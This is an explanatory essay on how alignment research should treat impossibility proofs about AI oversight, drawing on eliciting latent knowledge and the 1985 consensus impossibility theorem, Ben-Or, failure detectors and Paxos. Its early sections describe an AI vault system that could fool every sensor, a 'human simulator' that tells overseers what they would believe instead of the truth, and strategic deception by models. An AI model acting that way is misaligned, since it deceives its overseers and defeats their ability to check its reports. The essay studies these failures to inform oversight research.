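# How alignment research should respond to impossibility proofs about oversight

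## What oversight is and what an impossibility proof about it contains

AI oversight means judging what an AI system does and correcting it, either directly or through tools that act on people's behalf. Part of alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, asks whether oversight can still work once a system knows things that the people in charge of it cannot check. Some of the answers are impossibility theorems, which are proofs that no method of a stated kind meets a stated requirement under stated assumptions. Such a proof sometimes settles the question. Computer scientists who study networks of machines have worked with impossibility proofs since the 1970s, and their experience suggests that how much a proof settles depends on the exact methods, requirement and assumptions it covers.

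*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervening. In one of its examples, software looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head, and a senior radiologist audits its diagnoses. Intervening can mean correcting a single diagnosis, halting the process or retraining the software. To intervene in any of these ways, the overseer must understand enough to recognise when to act and must have the power to do so. The radiologist meets the first condition because a radiologist can read a scan without the software's help.

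The volume of AI-written code can already erode that understanding. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites company reports that AI now writes at least 75 percent of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Developers also increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that human operators may then struggle to verify the oversight system itself.

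Volume is mostly a problem of time and attention, though. As a remedy, Bodkin and colleagues propose an audit in which the responsible staff explain their work without AI assistance, which presupposes that a person could understand the work with enough effort. The impossibility proofs concern a harder case, in which the overseers have all the time they want and still cannot tell whether the system's answer is right.

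### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the harder case with an imagined vault. An AI system operates the vault's sensors and actuators to protect a diamond from thieves. The system's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and a model learns to predict their judgments. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage would be judged highly.

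People judge the footage because many of the action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. But a plan that keeps the diamond on its pedestal produces the same footage as one that ends with a convincing fake in its place or with someone tampering with the camera, so all of these plans get the same high rating. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, but they do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated system might find a plan that fools every sensor.

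The predictor seems to have the information the overseers lack. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond *because* a robber is about to tamper with the camera, then its computation must account for the tampering. The diamond's location is a latent variable, meaning a fact that the party asking the question cannot observe directly. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a capable model to report honestly what it believes, including about facts its overseers cannot check. If the vault's overseers could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get an honest "no", they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft would happen.

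The obvious way to get honest answers is to train the model on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell exactly what happened. The model is rewarded for correct answers, in the hope that it will also answer the hard questions honestly. Christiano and colleagues describe two models that this training could produce. The "direct translator" puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the footage would conclude and gives that as its answer. People are always right on the easy cases, so the two models give identical answers and earn identical scores. Their answers differ only when a theft is too clever for people to notice, in which case the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that all is well. Labelling errors make the problem worse, because the simulator reproduces them and the translator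 loses points for contradicting them.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) renames the second model the evaluation simulator. The evaluator is the person or mechanism that scores a model's answers during training. The 2021 vocabulary remains in use; *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which describes a training method, introduces the problem through the same pair of models.

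Christiano and colleagues studied the problem as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a case where it fails. In one round, the builder suggests that a trusted person should operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label what really happened. A model that merely copies the onlookers' answers will then get some training questions wrong. The breaker replies with a model that simulates a much more careful onlooker, one who checks for every trick a human operator could have thought of. That model does as well in training as one that answers honestly, but it misses a theft that exploits a physical principle no human knows.

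The breaker needs only a plausible case in which training produces such a model, and does not have to show that this is probable. This is because the game is about worst-case guarantees, which hold in every situation the assumptions allow, however rare. The standard is this strict because a method that works on systems of roughly human ability might fail soon after they surpass that level, with little warning and too little time to find a replacement.

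The breaker can claim a failure only if the question concerns something concrete, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. Borderline questions, such as whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, do not count. Training with the builder's solution may take only a little more computation than training the same system without it, and the system must remain about as good at its original task.

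Every method in the 2021 report failed on some counterexample, but this did not prove that a worst-case solution is impossible, and Christiano still gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that one exists. In 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if the feedback is perfect during training.

### Honesty, truth and deception

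An honest answer can be false. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who must decide whether a player is offside and relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time. This time the linesmen are wrong, so the referee makes the wrong call. The call is honest because it reports the referee's best guess, but it is not truthful.

An honest answer is the one the model considers most probable, and a truthful answer is the one that is correct. ELK asks for honesty because truthfulness can be too much to demand of a system that may lack the information. Bad judgment can also make an honest answer false. Suppose a second referee has perfect linesmen but is convinced that someone has bribed them, and so overrules a correct call. That referee is also honest but wrong, despite having all the relevant information. Overseers who discover a false answer therefore cannot conclude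 that the model misreported its beliefs unless they know what those beliefs were.

In the broad sense, a deception detector is any method that flags when a model asserts what it believes to be false. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus more narrowly on strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes a model that is merely mistaken and one that states a known falsehood with no intent to deceive. They compare a stick insect, whose body misleads predators without any decision on the insect's part, with a poker player who bluffs because of what the opponent will come to believe, and they are concerned with deception like the poker player's.

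Many proposed detectors are probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes a text. *Telling FIBS* (2026) gives a typical recipe. The language model stays frozen, and only the probe learns. In the simplest version the probe takes the list of activations *h* at one layer of the model, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results:

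*score = w · h + b*

(The actual recipe first rescales *h*.) Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that transcripts containing falsehoods tend to get positive scores and the rest negative ones. The probes that *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines are all linear in this way, but they are trained on different data, such as simple true and false statements for one probe and role-play scenarios in which the model either deceives or replies honestly for another.

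Probes matter to the argument about ELK because they use information that is not in the answers. A direct translator and a human simulator can give the same answer while computing it in different ways. A proof about methods that use only the answers does not cover probes, but whether a probe can detect the difference is an empirical question.

### The parts of an impossibility theorem

That last point depends on reading a theorem's assumptions closely, and a small example from another field is good practice. *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (Lynch, 1989) surveys the theory of systems in which many separate processes have to coordinate. It begins with a result by Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard about two programs that share something only one of them may use at a time, such as a printer. The programs coordinate through a single shared variable, which either can read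 and update in one step. Cremers and Hibbard proved that a variable with only two possible values is not enough if the programs must also get fair access to the printer.

The theorem has four parts. The first is a model of the world, in which two programs may each ask for the printer at any time and either may run faster than the other. The second is the set of tools allowed, here one variable with two values. The third is the requirement that the programs never use the printer together, that someone always gets it eventually, and that access is fair. The fourth is a quantifier, the phrase that sets how the claim applies across methods and situations: *for every* method built from these tools, *there is some* sequence of events in which the requirement fails.

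Most of the work was in getting the parts right. According to Lynch, earlier papers on the printer problem had offered one algorithm after another without stating precisely what the algorithms were for, and each paper in effect solved a slightly different problem. That imprecision may be acceptable when designing an algorithm, but anyone who wants to rule out all algorithms has to describe the requirement and the permitted methods separately and exactly. Even "the system keeps making progress" turned out to need qualification, since no system can guarantee progress if its programs may halt halfway through.

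A precise statement also shows the limits of the result. A fair solution exists if the variable can take a third value, and two values are enough if the solution doesn't have to be fair. Neither case contradicts the theorem, because each changes the problem it addresses.

The quantifier is the part that readers most easily overlook. "For every method there is some situation" doesn't specify how many such situations there are or how often they occur. A method might fail in one sequence of events out of a billion and the theorem would still hold. The theorem also doesn't imply that one particular situation defeats every method, because each method may fail in a different one. An impossibility theorem is stronger when its requirement is modest and its tools are generous, because it then also rules out meeting a stricter requirement with worse tools.

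The vault fits the same scheme. The world contains a predictor, a diamond and overseers who see only footage. The tools might be rewards for answers that the overseers judge correct. The requirement is that the trained model reports honestly, and much depends on whether that means *certainly*, *usually* or *on the questions that matter most*.

### Two situations that look the same

In the printer proof, the variable has only two values, so it must hold the same value in many different situations. Cremers and Hibbard showed that two of those situations call for opposite behaviour from the first program. In one, the second program is using the printer, and in the other it has not asked for it. The first program must eventually go ahead if nobody is using the printer, but going ahead while the second program is using it breaks the rule. Because the first program is in the same internal state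 and reads the same value in both situations, its next steps must be the same, so it does the wrong thing in one of them.

This is indistinguishability, meaning that two situations that need different responses look the same to whoever must respond. The vault gives an even shorter proof. Suppose the overseers' verdict depends only on the footage. In one situation the diamond is safe and they should accept the plan. In another a thief has it, the footage is identical, and they should reject the plan. Identical footage leads to the same verdict, however carefully the overseers study it, and that verdict is wrong in one of the two situations. They could reject both plans to be safe, but then they would reject a good one.

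The same argument applies during training. If the evaluator scores only answers, and the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers to every training question, then no scoring rule can score the translator higher. An extra camera or a probe helps only if its reading differs between the two situations.

Lynch surveyed more than a hundred impossibility proofs in distributed computing and found that they all rest on one idea. Each process has only local knowledge, so it behaves the same way in any two possible runs of the system that look the same to it. The survey includes the field's best-known result, the 1985 proof about consensus, which is the problem of getting several computers to settle on one value although some may fail.

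Researchers can respond to such a proof in three broad ways. They can stop trying to devise an algorithm, and Lynch calls knowing when to give up the most obvious use of impossibility results. They can replace part of the theorem's assumptions with something under which a method does exist, which is called a relaxation. Or they can carry on as before because they regard the worst case as irrelevant, like the optimists in Christiano and colleagues' report who expect ELK to be easy in practice, even for arbitrarily intelligent systems.

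## The 1985 proof that consensus is impossible

The consensus problem has a practical origin in databases. When a bank keeps its accounts on several computers, a transfer may change records on two of them, and both must apply their changes or both must discard them. Otherwise money disappears or comes from nowhere. Either computer may have to reject its change, so the two must exchange messages and agree on a decision. Database engineers call this the transaction commit problem, and it is easy to solve if no computer or connection ever fails.

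The classic solution, two-phase commit, makes one computer the coordinator, as Gray and Lamport describe in *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (2004). The coordinator asks every participant to prepare. A participant that replies "prepared" may no longer abort on its own. Once all of them have replied, the coordinator tells them to commit, but if a reply takes too long, it tells them to abort. If the coordinator fails just after the last reply, the participants cannot know which decision it made, and they have to wait until someone repairs it. Engineers tried to fix this by letting another computer take over. But a participant might then receive messages from two computers both acting as coordinator, and according to Gray and Lamport, preventing that is as difficult as the commit problem.

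### Agreement, validity and termination

In the simplest version of consensus, each computer starts with an input of 0 or 1. At some point it may *decide*, which means permanently recording 0 or 1 as its output. A protocol, the set of rules the computers follow, has to meet three requirements. Agreement means no two computers decide differently. Validity means that if all the inputs are the same, no computer decides the other value. Termination means every computer that doesn't crash eventually decides. Without validity the problem would be trivial, since the computers could ignore their inputs and always decide 0.

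Agreement and validity are safety properties, which guarantee that something bad never happens, while termination is a liveness property, which guarantees that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction exact in *Defining Liveness*. A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing later can undo the violation. Agreement, for example, fails when a second computer decides differently from the first. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite stretch of a run. A protocol that has run for a year without a decision has not yet violated termination, because it might decide tomorrow. Showing a violation requires considering the entire infinite run, as Lamport (2019) explains in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*.

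Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of a program's runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. This helps when reading an impossibility proof, because one part may be harder to satisfy than the other. For example, a consensus protocol can easily satisfy the safety properties of agreement and validity if it is allowed to wait forever.

### What the theorem rules out

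In *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, Lynch (2025) recalls how the theorem came about. Lynch had been working on consensus in synchronous systems, where computers proceed in step, and wondered what would happen without that restriction. In the summer of 1982, Lynch learned that Michael Fischer had been thinking about the same question because of its use in databases. Michael Paterson joined them, and the three looked for an algorithm and an impossibility proof at the same time. They found the proof, and the journal version appeared in 1985.

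*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) assumes an asynchronous system, where there is no upper limit on how long a message or a computing step may take. Messages may arrive out of order, but the network delivers each one correctly and exactly once, provided the recipient keeps running. At most one computer may fail, and only by stopping. The computers are deterministic, so the same internal state and the same incoming message always lead to the same next step. They have no synchronised clocks and cannot detect that another computer has stopped.

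Under these assumptions, no protocol can guarantee all three requirements. Every protocol that satisfies agreement and validity has some run in which no computer ever decides, even though at most one computer crashes and every message to a working computer arrives.

The theorem is strong because it holds even when each computer has unlimited memory and can send a message to all the others in a single step. Its requirements are also weaker than any real application would want. Fischer and colleagues require only that *some* computer eventually decides and that 0 and 1 are both possible outcomes, perhaps for different inputs. The second requirement is their validity condition. *On the Decidability of Distributed Tasks with Output Sets under Asynchrony* (2026) derives the theorem as a corollary of a more general result, with equally weak requirements. Each run must produce a single output value,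 and at least two runs must produce different ones. Relaxing validity is therefore unlikely to avoid the impossibility.

### A starting point with both outcomes open

In the proof, a *configuration* is the internal state of every computer together with all the messages still on their way. Fischer and colleagues call a configuration bivalent if both outcomes are still reachable, depending on which messages arrive first and whether a computer crashes, and univalent if only one is. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a website on distributed computing, calls them "uncommitted" and "committed" instead, and notes that the computers may be unable to tell which kind of configuration they are in. In a bivalent configuration no computer has decided yet, because a decision for 0 would have excluded 1.

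The first half of the proof shows that every protocol that tolerates a crash has at least one bivalent starting configuration. If a protocol had none, the inputs alone would fix the outcome. With three computers, the inputs 000, 001, 011 and 111 form a sequence in which each step changes one computer's input. By validity, the first leads to 0 and the last to 1, so the outcome must switch somewhere along the sequence. In the table, it switches in the middle.

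| Inputs | Supposed outcome | Inputs that remain if the second computer crashes at once |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 _ 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 _ 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 _ 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 _ 1 |

The two middle rows differ only in the input of the second computer. If that computer crashes before it sends anything, the first and third computers are in the same position in both rows. They have to decide without it, since the protocol tolerates one crash, and they must reach the same decision in both rows. If they decide 0, then 011 can lead to either decision, and if they decide 1, then 001 can, so one of the two rows is bivalent. The same argument works if the switch comes elsewhere in the line, with a different computer crashing.

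### Keeping the outcome open forever

The second half of the proof uses an imaginary scheduler that chooses which computer acts next and which message it receives. The scheduler's goal is to prevent a decision, but it must eventually deliver every message. It keeps the computers in a queue and must deliver the oldest message waiting for the computer at the front, though it may let other steps happen first. That computer then moves to the back of the queue.

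Fischer and colleagues prove that the scheduler can always time the delivery of the oldest message, *m*, to its recipient, *p*, so that the configuration is still bivalent afterwards. The proof is by contradiction and assumes that delivering *m* fixes the outcome no matter when it happens. Both outcomes are reachable at the start, so delivering *m* must fix the outcome at 0 at some moments and at 1 at others. As in the line of inputs, there must then be two neighbouring moments, separated by a single step *s*, between which the result switches. We can assume that delivering *m* before *s* fixes the outcome at 0 and delivering it after *s* fixes it at 1.

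If *s* is a step by some computer other than *p*, the two computers act independently, so the system ends up in the same configuration whether *m* or *s* comes first. But that configuration would have to lead to 0 for one order and to 1 for the other, which is a contradiction.

So *s* must be a step by *p* itself, and the outcome depends on what *p* does first. Now suppose *p* stops just before either event. The other computers have to allow for a crash, so they eventually decide without *p*. But *p* may only have been slow, and can now resume. If it receives *m* straight away, the system is in a configuration that leads to 0, whereas if it takes step *s* first and then receives *m*, the configuration leads to 1. The others have already decided, and their decision is wrong in one of these cases. This contradicts agreement, so the original supposition was false and the scheduler can deliver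 *m* while leaving both outcomes open.

The scheduler repeats this for the next computer in the queue, and so on forever. Every computer keeps taking steps and every message arrives, but no computer ever decides.

No computer crashes in this endless run. The proof uses crashes only to establish what the protocol must be prepared for. A protocol that waits for every computer's input and then applies a fixed rule always finishes if none of them crashes, but one crash can stop it for good. A protocol that can always finish without a missing computer doesn't have this problem, but that same ability lets the scheduler keep it undecided even when all the computers are working. Constable (2011), in *Effectively Nonblocking Consensus Procedures Can Execute Forever*, turned this part of the argument into a procedure that takes a protocol for which one can always find some way to reach a decision and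 computes a run that never reaches one. Constable writes that, in principle, one could use it to build an "undefeatable attacker" against a protocol *because* the protocol is provably correct.

### Crashed or merely slow

The difficulty is that the other processes cannot tell whether a silent *p* has crashed or is only slow. In a synchronous system they could wait one full round and conclude from a missing reply that *p* had crashed, but in an asynchronous system no wait is long enough. *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, points out that even ten million failed attempts to receive a message would not prove a crash. If the others go ahead, they may contradict a decision that *p* has already made, and if they keep waiting, they may wait forever. The printer proof relies on the same kind of indistinguishability.

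Clocks alone are not enough for consensus if computers can still fall silent. Gafni and Losa (2023), in *Time Is Not a Healer, but It Sure Makes Hindsight 20:20*, examine a system in which all computers work in synchronised rounds and none crashes, but in each round some or all of the messages from one computer may be lost. The affected computer can change from round to round. Nicola Santoro and Peter Widmayer proved in 1989 that consensus is impossible in this system. Gafni and Losa show that with more than two computers it is equivalent to the 1985 system for consensus and similar tasks, so each impossibility theorem follows from the other.

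Their version of the impossibility depends on the affected computer being able to fall completely silent. If even one of its messages is guaranteed to get through in every round, a protocol by Santoro and Widmayer solves consensus.

There is little doubt that the theorem is correct. Lynch remembers that some leading researchers could hardly believe it and went over the proof several times. Others have since found several different proofs, and Gafni and Losa cite one that Benjamin Bisping and colleagues checked by computer. The practical implications were less clear. Systems researchers were designing commit protocols and arguing informally that they worked, and the theorem seemed to imply that they had to be wrong. Fischer and colleagues observed that the asynchronous commit protocols then in use all seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", a period when a delay in one computer could hold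 up everything. Their theorem showed that every such protocol must have one.

### What the 1985 paper left open

Fischer and colleagues also prove a second, positive theorem in the same paper. They give a protocol that always reaches consensus as long as more than half of the computers are alive at the start and none dies while it runs. The protocol works even if messages take arbitrarily long and nobody knows in advance which computers are dead.

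With five computers, each one announces itself and waits until it has heard from two others. It then sends out its input and the names of those two, and waits for the same information from the computers it heard from, from those that *they* heard from, and so on. From these reports, each computer works out a core group whose members have heard, directly or indirectly, only from one another. The group has at least three members, because each member heard from two others. Five computers cannot contain two separate groups of three, so there is only one core group, and all the computers identify it. They then apply the same rule to the group's inputs, such as taking the majority value, or 0 in a tie.

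Waiting is safe here because no computer crashes partway through. A computer that has sent one message will keep running, so its next message is certain to arrive, however late. Unlimited delays therefore do not make consensus impossible by themselves. Crashes alone do not either, since protocols that tolerate them in synchronous systems already existed. The impossibility depends on combining unlimited delays with a crash that can happen at any moment.

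Fischer and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that their result does "not show that such problems cannot be 'solved' in practice". They took it as a reason to change either the timing model or the requirement. They suggested making the model's assumptions about how long computers and messages take more realistic, or weakening the requirement, for example by demanding termination only with probability 1. A protocol that uses random choices can achieve this. Decentralized Thoughts explains that such a protocol still has endless runs, but their total probability is zero.

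According to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility*, designers can make the chance of an endless run arbitrarily small, and real networks are not always truly asynchronous. The journal version of the proof, published in 1985, already cited progress on both of its suggestions, and the consensus protocols that now run large systems came out of that work.

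## How working consensus protocols were built despite the proof

Brooker writes in *Distributed Consensus* that the 1985 theorem means that "exactly this problem is impossible in exactly this system model", but that people often take it to mean that consensus is impossible. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services, where databases depend on computers reaching agreement.

A working protocol must therefore differ from what the theorem describes in at least one way. *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*, a survey of the two decades after the proof, lists what researchers have added to the 1985 model: random choices, timing assumptions, failure detectors, and stronger ways for processes to synchronise. Other researchers kept the model but required less than full agreement. Each change has a drawback, and for some, researchers have also proved the smallest change that is enough.

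### Waiting for the network to settle

*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) describes networks that lie between the synchronous and the asynchronous. In one version, message delays have a limit but nobody knows what it is. In the other, called eventual synchrony, designers know the limit, but it holds only after some unknown moment, and before then messages may arrive late or get lost.

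Dwork and colleagues explain eventual synchrony as a game between a protocol designer and an adversary. In a synchronous network, the adversary sets the limit and the designer then writes a protocol for it. Under eventual synchrony, the adversary also chooses, after seeing the protocol, when the limit starts to hold. The protocol has to work for every choice, so it cannot rely on the limit holding by any particular time.

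After that, the limit has to hold only until the servers have decided. Gilbert and Lynch report in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* that if up to *f* servers may crash, the best possible protocol needs *f* + 2 rounds of good timing, one more than in a fully synchronous system.

Termination can depend on the network eventually settling, but agreement and validity must hold even while message timing is unreliable. If a protocol let two servers decide differently during an unreliable period and the network settled afterwards, that run would satisfy eventual synchrony but break agreement, so the protocol would be incorrect.

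Lynch recalls three ideas behind the 1988 protocol. First, agreement and validity took priority over termination. Second, the servers would make repeated attempts to reach a decision, each with a coordinator, so that an attempt begun in a quiet period would succeed. Third, locks would prevent different attempts from producing different decisions.

In a system of five servers, of which two may crash, the coordinator first asks all the servers which values they would accept. If at least three name the same value, the coordinator tells everyone to lock it, and decides once three servers have confirmed. A server that has locked a value accepts no other, and releases the lock only if it learns that another server has locked a different value in the same attempt or a later one. After a decision, three servers hold locks on the chosen value, so at most two could accept a rival value, and a proposal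 needs three. Once the network has settled, every working server decides within 24 rounds.

The cost is that fewer than half of the servers may crash, whereas a synchronous system can tolerate any number of crashes. To see why, suppose that a protocol for four servers could tolerate two:

- If all the inputs are 0 and servers C and D are dead, A and B must eventually decide 0 on their own.
- If all the inputs are 1 and A and B are dead, C and D must decide 1.
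- Now suppose that all four are alive, A and B have input 0, C and D have input 1, and messages between the two pairs arrive only after both pairs have decided. A and B cannot tell this from the case where C and D are dead, so they decide 0. For the same reason, C and D decide 1.

So the relaxed model has its own impossibility theorem, and getting around it requires a further change. Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer showed in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus* that even with a limit on message delays, consensus remains impossible if one computer can run arbitrarily slower than another.

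### Letting the servers toss coins

The 1985 theorem is about deterministic computers. In *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, Ben-Or (1983) responded to an early version of the proof by keeping the asynchronous network but letting each server toss a coin. He also relaxed the requirement that the protocol terminate in every run, requiring only that it terminate with probability 1. Without this second change the coin would not help, because fixing the results of all the tosses in advance would produce a deterministic protocol, to which the theorem applies.

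With three servers, one of which may crash, each round of the protocol has two exchanges of messages. Each server first sends its current value, 0 or 1, to everyone and waits until it has two values, counting its own. It cannot wait for all three because one may have crashed. If the two values match, the server proposes that value to everyone, and otherwise it sends a question mark. It then waits for two of these second messages. If both propose the same value, it decides on that value. If only one is a proposal, it adopts the proposed value for the next round. If neither is a proposal, it tosses a coin to choose its next value.

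The coins affect how long the servers take to decide, but they cannot cause a disagreement. A proposal requires matching values from two of the three servers, so no two servers can propose different values in the same round. If one server decides after seeing two proposals, every other server that finishes the round sees at least one of them and adopts the same value.

Suppose the messages arrive in an order that makes all three servers toss coins. The coins agree in two of the eight equally likely results, 000 and 111, so the chance of agreement is 1/4. If they agree, the servers all start the next round with the same value and decide. If not, they may have to toss again. The chance that the coins still haven't agreed is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6 percent, after ten rounds of tosses and about 0.3 percent after twenty, and it keeps shrinking towards zero.

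With *n* servers, the chance that all the coins agree is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which halves with every added server. The average number of rounds of tossing is therefore 2ⁿ⁻¹.

| Servers tossing coins | Chance that all the coins agree | Average rounds of tossing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 16 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 512 |
| 20 | 1/524,288 | 524,288 |

This simplification assumes that every server tosses in every round and that only unanimous coins help. A hostile scheduler could also look at some of the coins before choosing which messages to deliver next. In *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm*, Aguilera and Toueg (2012) gave what they believe is the first full proof that the protocol withstands such a scheduler whenever fewer than half of the servers may crash. They showed that, whatever the scheduler does, each pair of rounds has some lucky combination of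 tosses that leads to a decision. A pair of rounds involves at most 2*n* tosses, so the chance of getting that combination is at least 2⁻²ⁿ. For three servers that is only 1/64, but the servers can repeat the rounds as many times as they need.

They also found that making all the servers share one coin can break the protocol, even though tosses that always agree should help the servers decide sooner. With a shared coin, if the number of servers that may crash is at least a third of the total, the scheduler has at least a 50 percent chance of preventing a decision forever.

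Ben-Or acknowledged that the expected number of rounds may be exponential, but it stays constant if the number of faulty servers is at most on the order of the square root of the total. A large set of coin tosses usually has a surplus of heads or tails of roughly that size, which can give one value a majority even when some messages are missing. The protocol can be much faster without a hostile scheduler. Brooker simulated 100,000 runs with five servers, one of them faulty, and found that the number of rounds was surprisingly low. Randomized protocols still need a working majority, because if half of the servers could crash, a scheduler could imitate a split network, as in the four-server example.

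### Detectors that may be wrong

The 1985 proof depends on the servers being unable to tell a crashed server from a slow one. Chandra and Toueg addressed this in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* by giving each server a failure detector, a component that lists the servers it suspects have crashed. The detector may list a working server by mistake and remove it later, and detectors on different servers may disagree.

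The weakest kind of detector they considered has to satisfy two conditions from some point onward. Each crashed server must be permanently suspected by at least one working server, and at least one working server must not be suspected by any working server. Such a detector can still make infinitely many mistakes, and some working servers may be suspected by all the others for the entire run.

Servers can combine their lists to make a somewhat stronger detector, in which every working server eventually suspects every crashed one. Harvard's lecture notes *Failure detectors* explain how a consensus protocol uses this detector. A different server leads each round. The leader collects values from a majority and proposes one of them, and the others wait for the proposal. Only this last step needs the detector, because the servers are waiting for one particular server, while in every other step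 replies from any majority are enough. A server whose detector lists the leader sends a refusal and moves on to the next round. The refusal signals to a leader that is still running when to give up. Eventually the lead passes to a server that nobody suspects, and that round succeeds.

If the detector never meets its conditions, the servers may never reach a decision, but they still cannot reach conflicting ones. Researchers in AI oversight can also ask how wrong a deception detector can be and still be useful.

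In practice, failure detectors use time-outs. Each server regularly sends a message to show that it is still running, and the others suspect it of having failed if the message is late. After a false alarm, they stop suspecting it and wait longer next time. No method of building such a detector, including this one, can be guaranteed to work in a truly asynchronous network, because the detector would make consensus possible and contradict the 1985 theorem. So the detector still depends on an assumption about timing. Chandra and Toueg count at least 34 models of partial synchrony in the work of Dolev, Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, and argue that detectors can unify several of them. Designers can prove a protocol correct from the detector's two conditions, without specifying the length of any time-out.

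Consensus with these detectors also requires a majority of servers to keep working. A more accurate detector makes consensus possible no matter how many servers crash, as long as at least one working server is never suspected by any server, even at the start.

*The Weakest Failure Detector for Solving Consensus*, by Chandra, Hadzilacos and Toueg, proves that any detector that makes consensus possible must provide at least as much information as the two conditions require, because servers could use it to build a detector that satisfies both. *Simple CHT* (2013), which gives another proof for servers that share memory, describes this minimum as an oracle that eventually names the same working server to all servers. In effect, the servers must eventually agree on a leader, and according to Gilbert and Lynch, most practical protocols include a service for electing one. Anyone assessing a new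 detector-based protocol can therefore check where it gets this minimum information.

Designers can also combine relaxations. Aguilera and Toueg (1998), in *Failure Detection and Randomization*, describe a protocol that is certain to terminate if its failure detector is accurate and otherwise uses random coin flips to terminate with probability 1. It takes two rounds when there are no crashes or false alarms, which they consider the most likely case in practice.

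### Accepting some disagreement

Protocols that use timing assumptions, coins or detectors still require every server to decide on the same value. Chaudhuri weakened that requirement by introducing *k*-set agreement, in which the servers may decide on up to *k* different values, each of them some server's input. This is ordinary consensus when *k* is 1, and when *k* equals the number of servers, each can output its own input.

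Suppose five servers have the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and up to two may crash. Each server sends its input to the others, waits until it has three inputs including its own, and outputs the smallest. Any three of the five numbers include 1, 2 or 3, so no server outputs 4 or 5. The servers therefore output at most three different values, however long the messages take.

No protocol can reduce this to two values. As Gilbert and Lynch recount, a series of papers by several groups showed that asynchronous *k*-set agreement is possible if and only if at most *k* − 1 servers crash. Tolerating two crashes therefore means accepting up to three values. For *k* = 1, the result rules out tolerating even one crash, as the 1985 theorem does. The proofs revealed a connection with topology, and some of the papers shared the 2004 Gödel Prize.

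This relaxation only makes sense where a few different answers are acceptable. A bank couldn't use it, because one computer could commit a transfer while another aborts it. For measurements, approximate agreement, which Lynch and colleagues introduced, may be better. The computers start with different numbers and only have to end up close together. They can do this in an asynchronous network despite faults, by repeatedly discarding the most extreme values and averaging the rest.

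The goal can change while a system runs. Gilbert and Lynch describe an airline reservation system that relies on slightly outdated records while most seats are free, since there is still room for a few bookings missing from the records. As the plane fills, the system requires more accurate records.

### Five servers running Paxos

Most practical consensus systems assume eventual synchrony, according to Gilbert and Lynch. One of the best known is Leslie Lamport's Paxos, which Lynch considers a successor to the 1988 protocol. Paxos reaches consensus on one update after another, so that several servers can keep identical records. It also allows overlapping attempts at consensus and tolerates crashes that erase a server's working memory.

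Suppose five servers, A to E, control a lock on a file, and Ann and Ben have both asked for it. Any three servers form a majority. A acts as leader and starts attempt 1. It asks the other servers to ignore any attempt with a lower number and to report any value they have already accepted. B and C reply that they have accepted nothing, so A can propose either person and chooses Ann. Once A, B and C accept the proposal, the decision is final.

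The other three servers can do all this even if D and E have crashed. If a third server crashed, the remaining two could not form a majority, so they would make no new decisions until one of the crashed servers recovered. Adding a sixth server would not let the system keep working after a third crash, because a majority of six is four.

Now suppose D and E are running but A's messages to them are late. D's time-out expires, and D wrongly concludes that A has crashed. It starts attempt 2 and gets replies from C and E, which together with D make a majority. C reports that it accepted Ann in attempt 1. Paxos requires a new leader to propose the value from the highest-numbered attempt in the replies, so D also proposes Ann. Any other majority would have led D to propose Ann too, because any two groups of three out of five servers share at least one member.

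The false alarm might also come when only A and B have accepted Ann. In that case C, D and E have accepted nothing, so D can propose Ben. By joining attempt 2, these three servers have committed to ignoring attempt 1, so they refuse A's proposal when it arrives, and Ann cannot get a third acceptance in that attempt. If C, D and E accept Ben, the decision is final, and A and B adopt it when they receive the result.

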